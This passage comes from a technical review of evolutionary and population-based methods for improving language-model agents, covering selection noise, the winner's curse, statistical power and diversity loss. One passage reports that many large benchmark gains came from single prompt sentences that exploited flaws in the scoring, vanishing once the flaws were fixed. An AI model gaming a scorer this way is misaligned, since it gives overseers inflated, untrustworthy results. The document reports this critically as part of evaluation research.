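| CodeContests (competitive programming) | 6.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 35.2 |
| Six subjects in sequence | 81.9 | 84.0 | 83.2 | 87.1 |

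EvoChamber's advantage shrinks with a stronger model. With GPT-4.1-mini, it scored 79.6% on hard mathematics, compared with 76.4% for MemCollab and 67.5% for a single agent.

Sharing lessons mattered far more than managing the population. Without sharing, the population of specialists scored 76.3% on the six subjects, which was 10.8 points lower than with sharing and below the 81.9% of a single agent with no memory. Removing forking, merging, pruning and seeding lowered the score by less than one point in every phase of the run. Starting with three agents instead of 20 lowered the hard-mathematics score by only 1.1 points.

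Zhang and colleagues credit the selective routing of lessons from strong agents to weak ones, but their test removed sharing altogether and didn't compare selective sharing with giving every agent the same lessons. Comparing EvoChamber with MemCollab can't settle the question either, because the two differ in too many other ways. The routing was also less selective in practice than by design, because the system labelled most lessons as useful across subjects.

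One run on hard mathematics produced 93 verified lessons. Three agents wrote 72 of them, four others wrote the remaining 21, and the rest of the population wrote none. The same three agents were the only ones the program selected for further specialization, which it did 43 times. The population came to depend on a few members for ideas even though no champion's memory had replaced another agent's and the rules for forming teams deliberately brought in inexperienced agents.

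This concentration probably comes from how leaders are chosen. An agent that succeeds early is more likely to lead the next task of that kind, which gives it more experience and chances to write lessons. Which agent benefits is probably a matter of luck, since the agents began identical and a different one became the leading specialist in each of three runs. Concentration therefore persists without the broadcast, but the other agents keep their own memories in case the leading three turn out to be wrong.

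### The reply: weak lines cost compute

Supporters of copying the winner can accept that a weak member may hold something valuable and still doubt that finding out is worth the resources. The best test of the basic premise provides evidence both for and against their position.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, took the final agents from four evolutionary methods, including GEPA, and used the same procedure to make three modified versions of each. They tested four settings, with two kinds of harness and two sets of tasks. The highest-scoring agent's modified versions did not have the largest average improvement in any setting. Stricter rules for admitting new versions also lost good ones. The original rules kept the best candidate in 15 of 16 cases, while a rule that also limited losses on individual tasks kept it in only six.

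This supports keeping several lines, but a larger improvement does not always mean a higher score. If a champion at 60 has offspring at 62 and a weaker agent at 50 has offspring at 57, the weaker agent's line improved more, but the champion's line is still ahead. Chance exaggerates the difference in improvement, because an agent whose score was partly lucky will seem to have disappointing offspring. A larger future gain also only helps a designer who can predict it, and on banking tasks, the selection rules of three existing methods found the best parent less often than random choice would have.

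The cost comparison also favours copying the top scorer. Over 20 generations, GEPA cost between $1,629 and $2,373, more than any other method in all four settings, and changed the average success rate by between −1.8 and +2.7 points. The researchers' own method, AGE, always takes the highest-scoring agent as the parent and considers lost abilities only to break ties. It cost between $983 and $1,481 and raised the average success rate by between 3.5 and 7.9 points. This shows that a method can do well without using weaker agents as parents, but not that picking the top scorer is best, because AGE also diagnoses failures and writes changes differently.

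It is also not certain that variety caused GEPA's high cost. HyperAgents, the cheapest method in all four settings, picks its parents at random, with better odds for higher scores. But GEPA's rule requires a score for every admitted prompt on every validation example. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of GEPA's runs go into this validation, which helps to choose between prompts but gives the model no information about how to improve them.

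Keeping every prompt that is best on at least one example also keeps some that were only lucky. Suppose a validation set has 20 very hard examples and any prompt has a 5% chance of solving each. A given prompt then has a 64% chance of solving at least one, and if the better prompts happened to fail on that example, GEPA will keep it as a possible parent. Repeating each example would expose most of these flukes but would take several times as many runs.

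A large population may also be unnecessary for an easy task. On text simplification, Guo and colleagues found that EvoPrompt did about as well with six prompts as with ten. EvoChamber uses about 3.6 times as much computation as a single agent, but less than asking one agent five times and taking a vote.

GEPA, EvoPrompt and GEA all end by choosing a winner, so much of the disagreement is about when to choose it. Suppose a designer has 100 attempts left and the leading line needs 40 to reach its next improvement. Giving that line all 100 attempts will get it there, while splitting them equally among four lines gives it only 25, which is too few. But if the leading line can't improve any further, all 100 attempts on it are wasted. The designer usually can't tell which case applies until many of the attempts have been used.

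## Is the top-scoring member really the best one?

Designers need scores to tell whether the champion is better than the agents its copies would replace, or, if they keep several lines alive, which lines are worth keeping. On the third view, populations have plenty of good candidates, but the scores are too noisy to identify them, so designers should improve the measurement before deciding what to copy.

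### How far luck can lift a score

Consider an agent that succeeds half the time. If p is its true success rate and it makes n attempts, its measured score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

If an agent's true success rate is p = 0.5 and it is scored on n = 50 trials, the standard error of its score is 7.1 percentage points, so scores of 43% and 57% would both be ordinary.

Suppose a program tests eight such agents, all equally good. Their average will be close to 50%, but selection picks the highest score. The highest of eight draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean, so the top scorer will get about 60%. If it takes the test again, its score will probably fall back towards 50%. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it grows with the population. The best of 40 equally good agents would look about 15 points better than it is.

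An agent whose top score was partly luck may still be the best one, so it also matters how often the better agent gets the higher score. Suppose one agent's true success rate is 3 percentage points higher than another's. With 50 attempts each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 points, and the better agent scores higher only about 62% of the time.

| Attempts per agent | Standard error | How much the best of eight equal agents seems to lead | Better of two agents, 3 points apart, scores higher |
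|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 10 points | 62% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 73% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 3 points | 83% |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 1.6 points | 97% |

Halving the error takes four times as many attempts, which is why this problem is expensive to solve.

With 50 attempts per agent, copying the top scorer is still better than copying an agent at random. Suppose the true success rates of eight agents vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best agent will be about 4.3 points above average. The top scorer will appear to be 11 points above average but will really be only 1.7 points above, so copying it gives about 40% of the gain from copying the best agent. With 500 attempts each, it gives about 80% of that gain.

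### Selection against a coin toss

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested the third view in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They define the resolution of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. They hypothesize that agents stop improving because the available improvements are smaller than this, not because the methods fail to propose any. The study covered seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 independent runs and over 10 million model calls. The methods, which include GEPA, change prompts, skill files, memories or harness code, but never weights. Several improve a single agent instead of a population, but they also have to choose which version to keep.

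To find out whether good candidates existed, the researchers had a language model write 100 skill files based on ten tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of difficult command-line jobs. An agent then used each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. It succeeded 49.2% of the time with a randomly chosen skill, and an estimated 61.8% of the time with the best of the 100 skills for each task. Most of that difference is the winner's curse, because the same calculation would give 58.4% even if all 100 skills were identical. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills were better, although under one alternative statistical assumption the gap shrinks to 2.2 points and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

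Zeng and colleagues also point to a skill that scored 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with 160 attempts per skill, the luckiest of 100 equally good skills could score nearly 10 points above the average, or somewhat less if some tasks are very easy or very hard.

The researchers then tested selection on a second set of 100 skills and 11 tasks. Each selector used one attempt per skill on a task, and the researchers estimated the skill's true quality from the remaining attempts, usually seven. A selector based on success or failure picked the better of two skills 49.7% of the time. The selection rules of GEPA and of SkillOpt-Lite, which edits a single skill file, used two attempts per skill and picked correctly 48.6% of the time. Language models that read the whole record of an attempt, but not its result, did no better,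 at 45.4% to 49.0%. Harmful skills made up 30.5% of the set and 62.1% of those that the single-attempt selector accepted, but the second figure is so uncertain that the selector may have been no worse than chance.

These selectors had very little data. If one skill succeeds at a task 55% of the time and another 45%, trying each once and breaking ties with a coin toss identifies the better one only 55% of the time. The estimates of true quality were also noisy, which pulls every selector's measured accuracy towards 50%. The experiment is good evidence that one or two attempts are too few, but it can't show that selection fails with 50 or 500.

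A more realistic test followed complete runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, with eight runs of each method on each of two models. During a run, every new version got one attempt at each of 18 validation tasks. By those scores, the agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When the researchers re-scored every version with eight attempts per task, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4. With only 18 attempts, the standard error can be as high as 12 points, so a program that keeps whichever version scores higher will record gains of this size even if none of its changes work.

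In 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, averaging 16 validation attempts per task instead of using one raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With single attempts, an ordinary version would sometimes score around 80% by luck. Later candidates had to beat that score to replace it but couldn't, and the run stalled within four rounds. A population that keeps its champion's old score has the same problem.

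This is the most direct evidence that noise was limiting the agents' performance. But the average gain of three points took 16 times as many validation attempts, and Zeng and colleagues don't compare it with the gain from using those attempts for more candidates or more runs.

### When one method beats another by three points

Noise also affects comparisons between methods. A method's score varies because the same finished agent scores differently from one test to the next (with variance σ²) and because separate runs of the method produce agents of different true quality (with variance τ²). On ALFWorld, using the small model GPT-5.4 nano, GEPA's agents averaged 60.6% and SkillOpt-Lite's averaged 55.4%. But the true quality of GEPA's agents varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points, more than the 5.2-point gap between the methods.

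To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about

N = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(τ² + σ²)/Δ²

runs of each method. In nine papers on agent evolution, Zeng and colleagues found 171 results in which the new method had a comparable rival. Its median lead was 3.4 points. None of those results came with an estimate of error, and only six averaged several runs. Detecting a lead of that size would take about five runs per method on SpreadsheetBench, ten on OfficeQA, 19 on ALFWorld and 23 on Terminal-Bench. With one run each, a comparison of four methods on Terminal-Bench would name the right winner 33% of the time, against 25% for a random guess.

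Testing each finished agent many times would reduce the number of runs on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three, because most of the variation there comes from the test. On ALFWorld, the number would fall only from 19 to nine, because the runs themselves turn out differently.

Some of the evidence for keeping several lines alive is no stronger than these results. EvoChamber led its closest rival on hard mathematics by 3.2 points with GPT-4.1-mini, and EvoPrompt's two versions differed by 0.8 points on average. GEA's 20-point lead on Polyglot is stronger evidence.

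The problem largely disappears when a score is exact, as when FunSearch's evaluator counts the points in a cap set. Zeng and colleagues note that methods that evolve such programs have accumulated gains steadily. They leave open whether their own findings apply to training weights. They also can't rule out that stronger models will be easier to score, but the typical noise was 3.5 to 4 points for each of the three models they tested on Terminal-Bench.

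### A change that won its screening test

*DynaHarness* (2026) documents one selection decision in unusual detail. In the paper, a simulated robot arm handles household objects, and a procedure revises the arm's skills after failures. One revision made the arm try a certain recovery move in more situations. On the six tasks the revision was meant to improve, the revised version succeeded in 74 of 120 attempts and the existing one in 67. On four other tasks, there was no net change.

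If the two versions were equally good and their attempts independent, the new one would lead by this much by chance about one time in five. The developers had planned to confirm any winner with 800 attempts per version across all 40 tasks. In that test, the new version succeeded 566 times and the existing one 582 times, so they kept the existing one.

Nearly all of the loss was in one group of ten tasks, where successes fell from 152 to 133 out of 200. The developers later ran both versions again on the same 200 starting positions, and each succeeded 153 times. The outcomes differed on only four of those positions, so luck alone is unlikely to have produced the earlier gap of 19. The existing version's 582 came from an earlier round, and conditions may have changed in between. A fair confirmation would have run both versions again at the same time.

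Another revision passed its screening test, then lost 79 successes on five tasks that involve putting something on a stove. On one of them, the robot went from 20 successes out of 20 to none. The revision had taken a method for putting objects into a microwave and applied it to other surfaces, including the flat top of the stove. Noise did not cause this failure, so more attempts on the original tasks would not have revealed it.

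Selection can still work when changes are large and tests are long. *DynaHarness* reports that four versions from successive stages of development scored 60.0%, 66.3%, 72.8% and 74.3% on the 800 attempts used for selection. On 800 new starting positions, they scored 60.9%, 65.9%, 74.2% and 75.2%. The order stayed the same and almost none of the gain was luck, although the last gain, one point on the new positions, is too small to be sure of. The tasks themselves were familiar, so the result doesn't show that the gains would carry over to different tasks.

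### Better measurements and their price

The easiest way to improve the comparison is to give both agents the same tasks. Suppose agents solve about 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each. If two agents each get a different random sample of 50 tasks, one may score higher because it got more easy ones, and the difference between their scores has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If they share the same 50 tasks, this source of luck cancels out and the standard error falls to 6 points. Getting the same precision with separate samples would take almost three times as many attempts. But sharing tasks doesn't help if both agents have a 50% chance of solving every task, because then the choice of tasks doesn't affect their expected scores.

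Repeating the attempts deals with that remaining luck. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, describes a tool that tests written instructions for programming agents by running the same tasks several times with a new instruction and several times without it. The tool keeps the instruction only if it helped overall and made no single task noticeably worse. This caution is reasonable, since one unchanged set of instructions scored 3.3 points differently when Giampieri measured it twice. But the tool kept only two of four instructions that he knew to be good.

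Running a fixed number of attempts wastes effort when the answer is clear early. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes a paired test that can stop early. The program gives the current agent and a candidate the same problems, and ignores any that both solve or both fail. It starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 when only the candidate succeeds, and halves it when only the current agent succeeds. If the stake reaches 20, the candidate replaces the current agent. Eight wins in a row are enough, as are ten wins with one loss. If the candidate is no better than the current agent, the stake has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the program checks the results.

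ZayxShawn compared the betting test with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score. The agents were small models of up to 3 billion parameters, and the rule reused the same 40 problems in every round. When there was no large improvement to find, the rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run on school mathematics. In a separate check on 120 problems, 72% to 100% of those changes brought no improvement. The betting test accepted fewer than one change per run. When ZayxShawn planted a harmful instruction that the agent could remove for a large gain, the betting test accepted only that change.

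The drawback is that the betting test can miss small improvements. When removing the planted instruction could add only about 18 points, the betting test gained 14 and the common rule 18. With bets of this size, a candidate's stake also tends to shrink unless it wins about 63% of the problems on which the two agents differ. A candidate that truly wins 60% is better than the current agent, but the test will usually reject it, no matter how many problems there are. Smaller bets would detect it, though more slowly. The guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so a population that tests 100 useless changes may accept about five of them.

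A simpler safeguard is to require a minimum lead before copying, as PBPT does with its replacement thresholds. If two agents are equally good and each makes 50 attempts, a given one will outscore the other by more than 16 points about 5% of the time. Requiring a 16-point lead would therefore block most lucky winners, but it would also block an agent that was truly 10 points better about three quarters of the time.

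Fresh attempts are a good way to check a champion, because the score that won the comparison is biased upwards and a new score isn't. If eight agents have made 400 attempts between them, giving the champion 50 more adds only an eighth to the total. Deciding whether the champion should replace another agent also requires a fresh score for that agent. New attempts at the old tasks can't correct for an unrepresentative set of tasks, as the stove example shows, and new tasks with reliable answers are often scarce.

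Successive elimination gives more attempts to the agents that are harder to separate from the best. The program gives every agent a few attempts, drops the weaker half, and divides the next part of the budget among the rest. With eight agents and about 400 attempts, it could give each agent 16, the best four another 33, and the last two another 66. The finalists would have 115 attempts each, instead of 50 under an equal split. However, an early cut can drop the best agent. After 16 attempts, an agent that is truly 10 points better than seven equal rivals still has more than a one-in-five chance of finishing in the bottom half.

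Some measures of an agent's work are less noisy than whether it succeeds. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues recorded how often an agent's checks of its own work produced readable error messages. This measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than success or failure. But an agent can score higher on it without solving more tasks, so the researchers recommend using such measures to diagnose problems rather than to choose winners.

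### Do large effects escape the criticism?

FORGE's reported gains are far larger than three points. Bogdanov and colleagues compared it with Reflexion in 12 cases, and FORGE won all of them. If each comparison had been a coin toss, the chance of that would be 1 in 4,096. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they share a simulator and reuse the same four models, but luck is still a poor explanation for the overall result.

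The resolution hypothesis predicts this kind of success, because a large improvement is detectable even in noisy scores. Zeng and colleagues found that large gains often came from a single change. For 27 model-benchmark pairs with gains above 3 points, they added one sentence, written for each benchmark, to the original prompt and recovered a median of 90% of the gain. Many of these sentences only exploited a flaw in the scoring, and the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points after the researchers fixed those flaws.

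Other large gains were real but had a simple cause. On ALFWorld, two methods that rewrite the harness improved two models by 16 to 32 points, because the original agent remembered only its last two steps. One run changed only the number of steps remembered and gained 29 points.

FORGE's gains could have a similar source. Its agents start without tactical advice, so one rule about restoring compromised machines early might account for much of the improvement. A simple test would be to add the most common rule from the champions' memories to an untrained agent. If that rule were enough, FORGE would still have been a way to find it, but a designer could get the same benefit without a population.

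A large final gain also doesn't show that FORGE chose the right champion at each stage. The heavy tail of CAGE-2 scores makes short tests especially misleading. The agent in the earlier example, which scores −15 except for a disaster in one episode out of ten, has a 59% chance of avoiding disaster over five episodes, but only about a 0.5% chance over 50. In a population of eight such agents tested for five episodes each, at least one will almost certainly avoid disaster and become champion with a perfect-looking average of −15. FORGE's selection could therefore be anything from reliable to nearly random, depending on how many episodes it uses to compare members.

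### Broadcasting a random member's memory

Researchers could test whether selection matters by removing it and leaving the rest of the method unchanged. One set of populations would broadcast the champion's memory after each stage, as FORGE does. Another would broadcast a randomly chosen member's memory at the same points. A third would consist of independent runs. All three would use the same number of agents and total episodes, and the researchers would choose the final agent in the same way and score it on fresh episodes.

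The earlier example, in which ten agents had four stages to learn three lessons, shows why the random broadcast is informative.

| Between stages | Chance that at least one agent learns all three lessons |
|---|---|
| Copy the most advanced agent's memory | 94% |
| Copy nothing | 24% |
| Copy a random agent's memory | 9% |

Copying at random does worse than not copying, because it usually replaces agents that have made progress with copies of one that hasn't. A program with noisy scores would fall between 9% and 94%. Below some level of scoring accuracy, the population would therefore do better without broadcasting.

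A fourth set of populations could broadcast a champion chosen using many extra episodes that don't count towards the budget. This would need too many episodes to be a practical training method, but it would show how much noise in the scores hurts performance. If it did much better than the ordinary champion broadcast, more accurate measurement would be worth the extra episodes. If the two did equally well, and both beat the random broadcast, the ordinary scores would already be good enough.

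The experiment would need several populations of each kind, because members that copy from one another aren't independent trials. If populations varied as much as single runs do on Terminal-Bench, detecting a 10-point difference would take about three populations of each kind, and detecting a 3-point difference would take about thirty.

Researchers who have saved every member's memory can check whether past champions were really the best without training any new populations. They can rescore the members of each past stage over several hundred episodes and see where the old champions rank. If the original scores carried no information, the champion of a ten-agent population would be the best member only about 10% of the time.

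## Does copying winners cost diversity, and does it matter?

Even if the scores correctly identify the best member, copying it could be a mistake, because the members it replaces might have led to something better. Researchers call this a loss of diversity, but they use "diversity" to mean several different things.

| Kind of diversity | A way to measure it |
|---|---|
| Ancestry | Count the original members that still have descendants |
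| Wording | Compare the members' texts, by the edits needed to turn one into another or by their embeddings |
| Behaviour | Put every member in the same situation and compare what they do |
| Tasks solved | Compare the share of tasks that at least one member solves with the share that the best member solves |

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

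These measures can disagree. In the refund shop, "Find the order by its number, never by name" and "Names are unreliable, so search with the order number" are worded differently but lead to the same behaviour. Agents that behave differently may also solve exactly the same tasks. Which tasks the agents solve matters most to a designer. Two agents that each solve 60 out of 100 tasks could together solve anywhere from 60 to 100, and only the additional tasks beyond 60 are a reason to keep both. Group-Evolving Agents uses a task-based measure to choose parents.

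A plain count of lineages can also mislead. If nine members of a population descend from one ancestor and the tenth from another, the count is two, but the population is nearly uniform. The effective number corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of members in line i, it is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

An even split between two lines gives 2, and a split of nine to one gives about 1.4.

### How fast one line takes over

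In a population of ten, a full broadcast leaves one ancestor after a single round. Truncation selection is slower. Suppose the bottom two members copy the top two in each round, and the champion's descendants keep leading. If every copy comes from the champion's line, that line grows from one member to three, five, seven, nine and then ten, and takes over in five rounds. Sometimes a member copies the runner-up in the first round instead, which raises the average to 5.3 rounds.

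Even if the rankings were random, one lineage would take over the population after about 32 rounds on average. A single surviving ancestor is therefore no proof that the ancestor was especially good.

Copying does not necessarily make the members all alike, since the copies then train on different problems and learn different lessons. In PBPT, Xu and colleagues found that the population kept using both of its weight-update formulas throughout training on Enigmata. PopuLoRA's problems also kept spreading into new kinds of program while it replaced adapters every ten steps.

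But the differences have to build up again after each broadcast. If ten agents each learn three different lessons between broadcasts, the next broadcast keeps three new lessons and deletes 27. The deletion matters less if many of the 27 are false or repeat one another. The loss also depends on how often the program copies, and researchers have studied copying frequency most closely in neural networks.

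### What frequent selection did to neural networks

Dalibard and Jaderberg, who both worked on the 2017 algorithm, examined how it favors quick gains in *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (FIRE PBT). Their main example is the learning rate. Lowering it usually improves a network's accuracy at once but slows later learning, so good schedules keep it high for much of training. Because the algorithm selects members only by their current scores, a member that lowers its learning rate early wins the next comparison, and other members copy its low rate.

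In one experiment, populations of 50 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a round of selection every 2,400 steps, or about two passes through the data. The schedule behind each population's best network was then used to train a new network from scratch. The new networks averaged 71.7% accuracy, against 76.6% with a hand-tuned schedule. This gap shows that the schedules themselves were poor, not just that the populations had been unlucky with their weights.

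FIRE PBT divides the population into groups. One group selects on current accuracy, as before. The others select networks that improve quickly once their learning rate drops. To test this, a separate worker called an evaluator copies a network from one of these groups and trains it with the settings of the next, greedier group. Suppose two networks both have 60% accuracy, and after equal further training their copies reach 68% and 65%. The network whose copy reached 68% gets the higher fitness. If an evaluator's copy is clearly improving faster than the best member of the greedier group, that member copies the evaluator's weights.

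FIRE PBT's replayed schedules averaged 76.5% with 50 workers, including the evaluators, and 76.0% with only 22, which is still far above the ordinary population of 50.

Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) tried a simpler remedy in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (MF-PBT). The method splits 32 agents into four groups of eight, which select every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million training steps, respectively. Agents in the slower groups have time to recover from a change that lowers their performance at first.

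The groups also exchange agents. If an agent from a slower group outperforms a weak agent, the weak agent copies its weights and settings. If the better agent is from a faster group, the weak agent copies only the weights and takes settings from the best agent in its own group. This prevents a learning rate that a fast group has cut too early from spreading to the slow groups.

The researchers compared MF-PBT with ordinary population-based training, which used 32 agents and selected every million steps, and with a random search by 32 agents that never copied one another. In each task, a simulated robot learned to move. The scores are averages over the middle half of the results from seven repetitions.

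| Robot | Random search, 50 million steps | Ordinary population, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | Ordinary population, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

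After 50 million steps, the ordinary population led the random search on three of the five robots, but after a billion steps it trailed on four. A short experiment would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about copying. On Walker2D, the population hardly improved between those two points, while the agents that never copied doubled their score.

Better measurement would probably not have prevented this. Each fitness score was an average over 512 episodes, so the scores gave a good estimate of which agent was ahead at the time. But the leading agent did not always have the most room to improve. The humanoid, for example, can earn a good reward by running on one leg. Changing that gait lowers the reward so much at first that frequent selection removes any agent that changes it.

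Doulazmi and colleagues fixed all the settings and let the agents copy only weights, to separate the effects of lost diversity from those of badly chosen settings. Copying then beat independent runs on HalfCheetah and Walker2D but could fall behind them on other tasks, which the researchers attribute to a loss of diversity. They inferred this from the scores and didn't measure how alike the agents had become. The explanation is plausible because the learning rates were fixed and so couldn't have collapsed.

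The same study gives good reason to keep copying. It also tested ordinary populations of 32 at each of the slower frequencies, and most beat the random search. Selecting every 50 million steps worked best for the humanoid and every 25 million for HalfCheetah. Saving old winners was less effective. On the humanoid task, the saved agents soon all came from the same mediocre solution, so going back to them did not help the population escape it. PBPT's pool of saved versions could fail in the same way.

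These populations copied far more often than most language-model populations do. Replacing eight agents every million steps means about 8,000 copies in a billion steps, or 250 per member. PBPT's run on Enigmata made about ten copies per member. The robot results show what too much copying can do, but not that ten copies per member is too many.

### How much variety is there to lose?

A broadcast destroys less diversity if the members would have written similar lessons anyway. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked each of 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. They measured how similar the answers' embeddings were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities from 0.71 to 0.82.

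*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same answers to measure how similar answers are when their ideas differ. Unrelated answers to different questions had a typical similarity of 0.11. Answers to the same question that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of such pairs were above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found 61% of all same-question pairs above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So some of the sameness is real, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be.

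Schaeffer and colleagues measured diversity by counting ideas directly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor for time and collected 750 answers, 80.5% of which compared time to a river. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.9. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so this is close to a worst case.

If agents' lessons are this similar, a broadcast deletes fewer unique lessons, and separate lines explore less, than the number of members or lines suggests. But a metaphor is an imperfect stand-in for a lesson, because an agent writes its lessons after a particular failure, and different failures should lead to more varied advice.

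### Does rewriting bring variety back?

After a broadcast, the members' texts are identical, and many systems rely on a language model to make them different again. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, tested how well a model does this without selection. A model rewrote a small program for steering an agent around a grid, then rewrote the result, and so on for 300 steps. They ran 150 such chains with 50 differently worded instructions and accepted every valid program.

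They counted both distinct programs and distinct structures. Two programs have the same structure if they differ only in details, such as turning left instead of right. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct structures in 300 rewrites. Classical mutation, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 143. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs.

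The number of structures a chain explored depended heavily on the instruction and also varied by model. "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" led to an average of 1.7 structures per chain, while "Generate a program that includes exploratory modifications" led to 140, about as many as random mutation. Claude Sonnet 4 never left its original structure under one instruction, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning reached 225 structures under another. Each model had only one chain per instruction, so the ranking of models is uncertain, but versions with reasoning consistently explored more. Today's stronger models may therefore do better than most of those in the study.

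Switching models may not help maintain diversity by itself. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had models paraphrase a text 15 times in a row and found that each version tended to resemble the one two steps earlier. Alternating between four models, or between four instructions, didn't break this two-step cycle. The models are old, and the result applies to wording, not ideas, because a paraphrase has to keep the original meaning.

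More varied wording doesn't guarantee more ideas either. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for startling or unusual metaphors, the answers' embeddings spread out, and the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could easily have been chance.

These experiments leave out the new experience a learning agent gains between broadcasts. Gurkan and colleagues gave the model a program and an instruction, but no task and no record of a failure. A FORGE agent writes new advice after a bad episode, and that episode may contain something no other member has seen. It is therefore doubtful that rewriting alone would restore variety after a broadcast. Rewriting after different experiences could work much better, but none of these studies measured that.

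### Does more variety lead to better agents?

Studies of evolutionary search with language models offer some evidence that variety helps. In *ShinkaEvolve* (2025), a model improves programs that pack circles into a square. Choosing parents at random, with better odds for better programs, beat both always choosing the best program and always going back to the original, so this search benefited from both selection and some variety.

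*HarnessBank* (2026) keeps the best agent harness of each kind. In most areas, the final harness combined mechanisms from more than one kind, including some that would have disappeared if only the overall winner had survived. On one benchmark of professional work, a harness that ranked below the winner in training had the largest gain on the test, 11.5% against the winner's 9.2%. This result is weaker evidence, because a lower-ranked harness will sometimes beat the winner by luck.

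The benefit can also be small or absent. *LEVI* (2026) groups programs by their features and keeps the best in each group. On one scheduling problem, the full version kept programs from four of five families and reached a best score of 50.4. With less useful features, 77% of the programs came from two families and the best score was 49.3. On a second scheduling problem, every program came from one family in every setup the researchers tried.

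Some studies treat variety itself as a result. *EvoPref* (2026), which evolves adapters that balance helpfulness against harmlessness, reports that they covered 82.5% of the different balances with its rule favouring unusual members and 70.0% without it. This shows that the rule preserves variety, but not that it improves any single adapter. In *DEI* (2026), a team of different models found more kinds of solution than a team using one model with the same total compute, but the single-model team scored higher when solution quality also counted.

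### What each side should expect

The arguments for copying the winner and for keeping several lines lead to some of the same predictions. The predictions differ only later in a run or when the tasks change.

| Measurement | If copying the winner is right | If keeping several lines is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early score | Broadcast leads | Broadcast leads | Mixed for the robots, which used a milder form of copying |
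| Late score | Broadcast stays ahead | Broadcast stalls and others pass it | Depends on frequency for the robots; missing for broadcast memories |
| Tasks solved by at least one member | Recovers between broadcasts | Shrinks over repeated broadcasts | Missing |
| Score on new tasks | The champion's lessons carry over | Other lines have lessons the champion lacks | Missing |

FORGE's results don't show which side is right. Bogdanov and colleagues report higher returns and fewer major failures, but both sides would expect that from a broadcast that has not yet stalled. Measuring how similar the members' memories became would help, but a drop in diversity would settle the question only if performance later dropped too.

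The most useful experiment would run one system in three ways. After each stage, one set of populations would copy the champion's memory to every member. In a second set, only the bottom fifth would copy from the top fifth. The third would copy nothing until the end. Every population would have the same total compute, as in the proposed test of random broadcasts, but the stages would continue well after the populations with full broadcast stopped improving.

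At several points, the researchers would choose one agent from each population by the same rule and test it on fresh episodes of the old task and on new tasks. In CAGE-2, one new task could use the other attacker, Meander, and another could use a network with a different layout. The researchers would then let the whole population learn on the new tasks for a few stages, because a varied population might score no better at first but adapt faster. Throughout, they would record how many tasks at least one member of each population could solve.

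If the full broadcast stalled and the partial one didn't, copying to every member would probably be the cause. A fourth set of populations, with full broadcasts a fifth as often, would show whether waiting longer between broadcasts is enough to prevent the stall, as it often was for the robots.

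## When should a strong solution be frozen, and what goes stale?

Once a population has a strong member, a program can keep training it or freeze it. A frozen member stays in the population but no longer changes. Designers freeze members to save compute, to protect a good solution from later damage, or to keep a fixed opponent or reference. The right rule for when to freeze a member depends on which of these purposes it serves.

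Freezing a member that has met its target saves compute because that member no longer uses episodes that could help others learn. Saving compute seems to be the main effect of graduation in FORGE, since the gains remained when Bogdanov and colleagues switched graduation off.

Protection matters because further learning can make a good agent worse. *When Should Agents Remember?* found that a memory update had a 5.8% risk of harm on web-browsing tasks. If each update carries that risk independently, there is about an even chance that at least one of an agent's next twelve updates will be harmful. *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which repeated updates degraded useful memories. But a program can protect a solution by saving a frozen copy and letting the original continue to learn. Saving a written memory takes almost no storage, so the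 risk of damage alone is a weak reason to stop training a member.

### AlphaStar's league of past players

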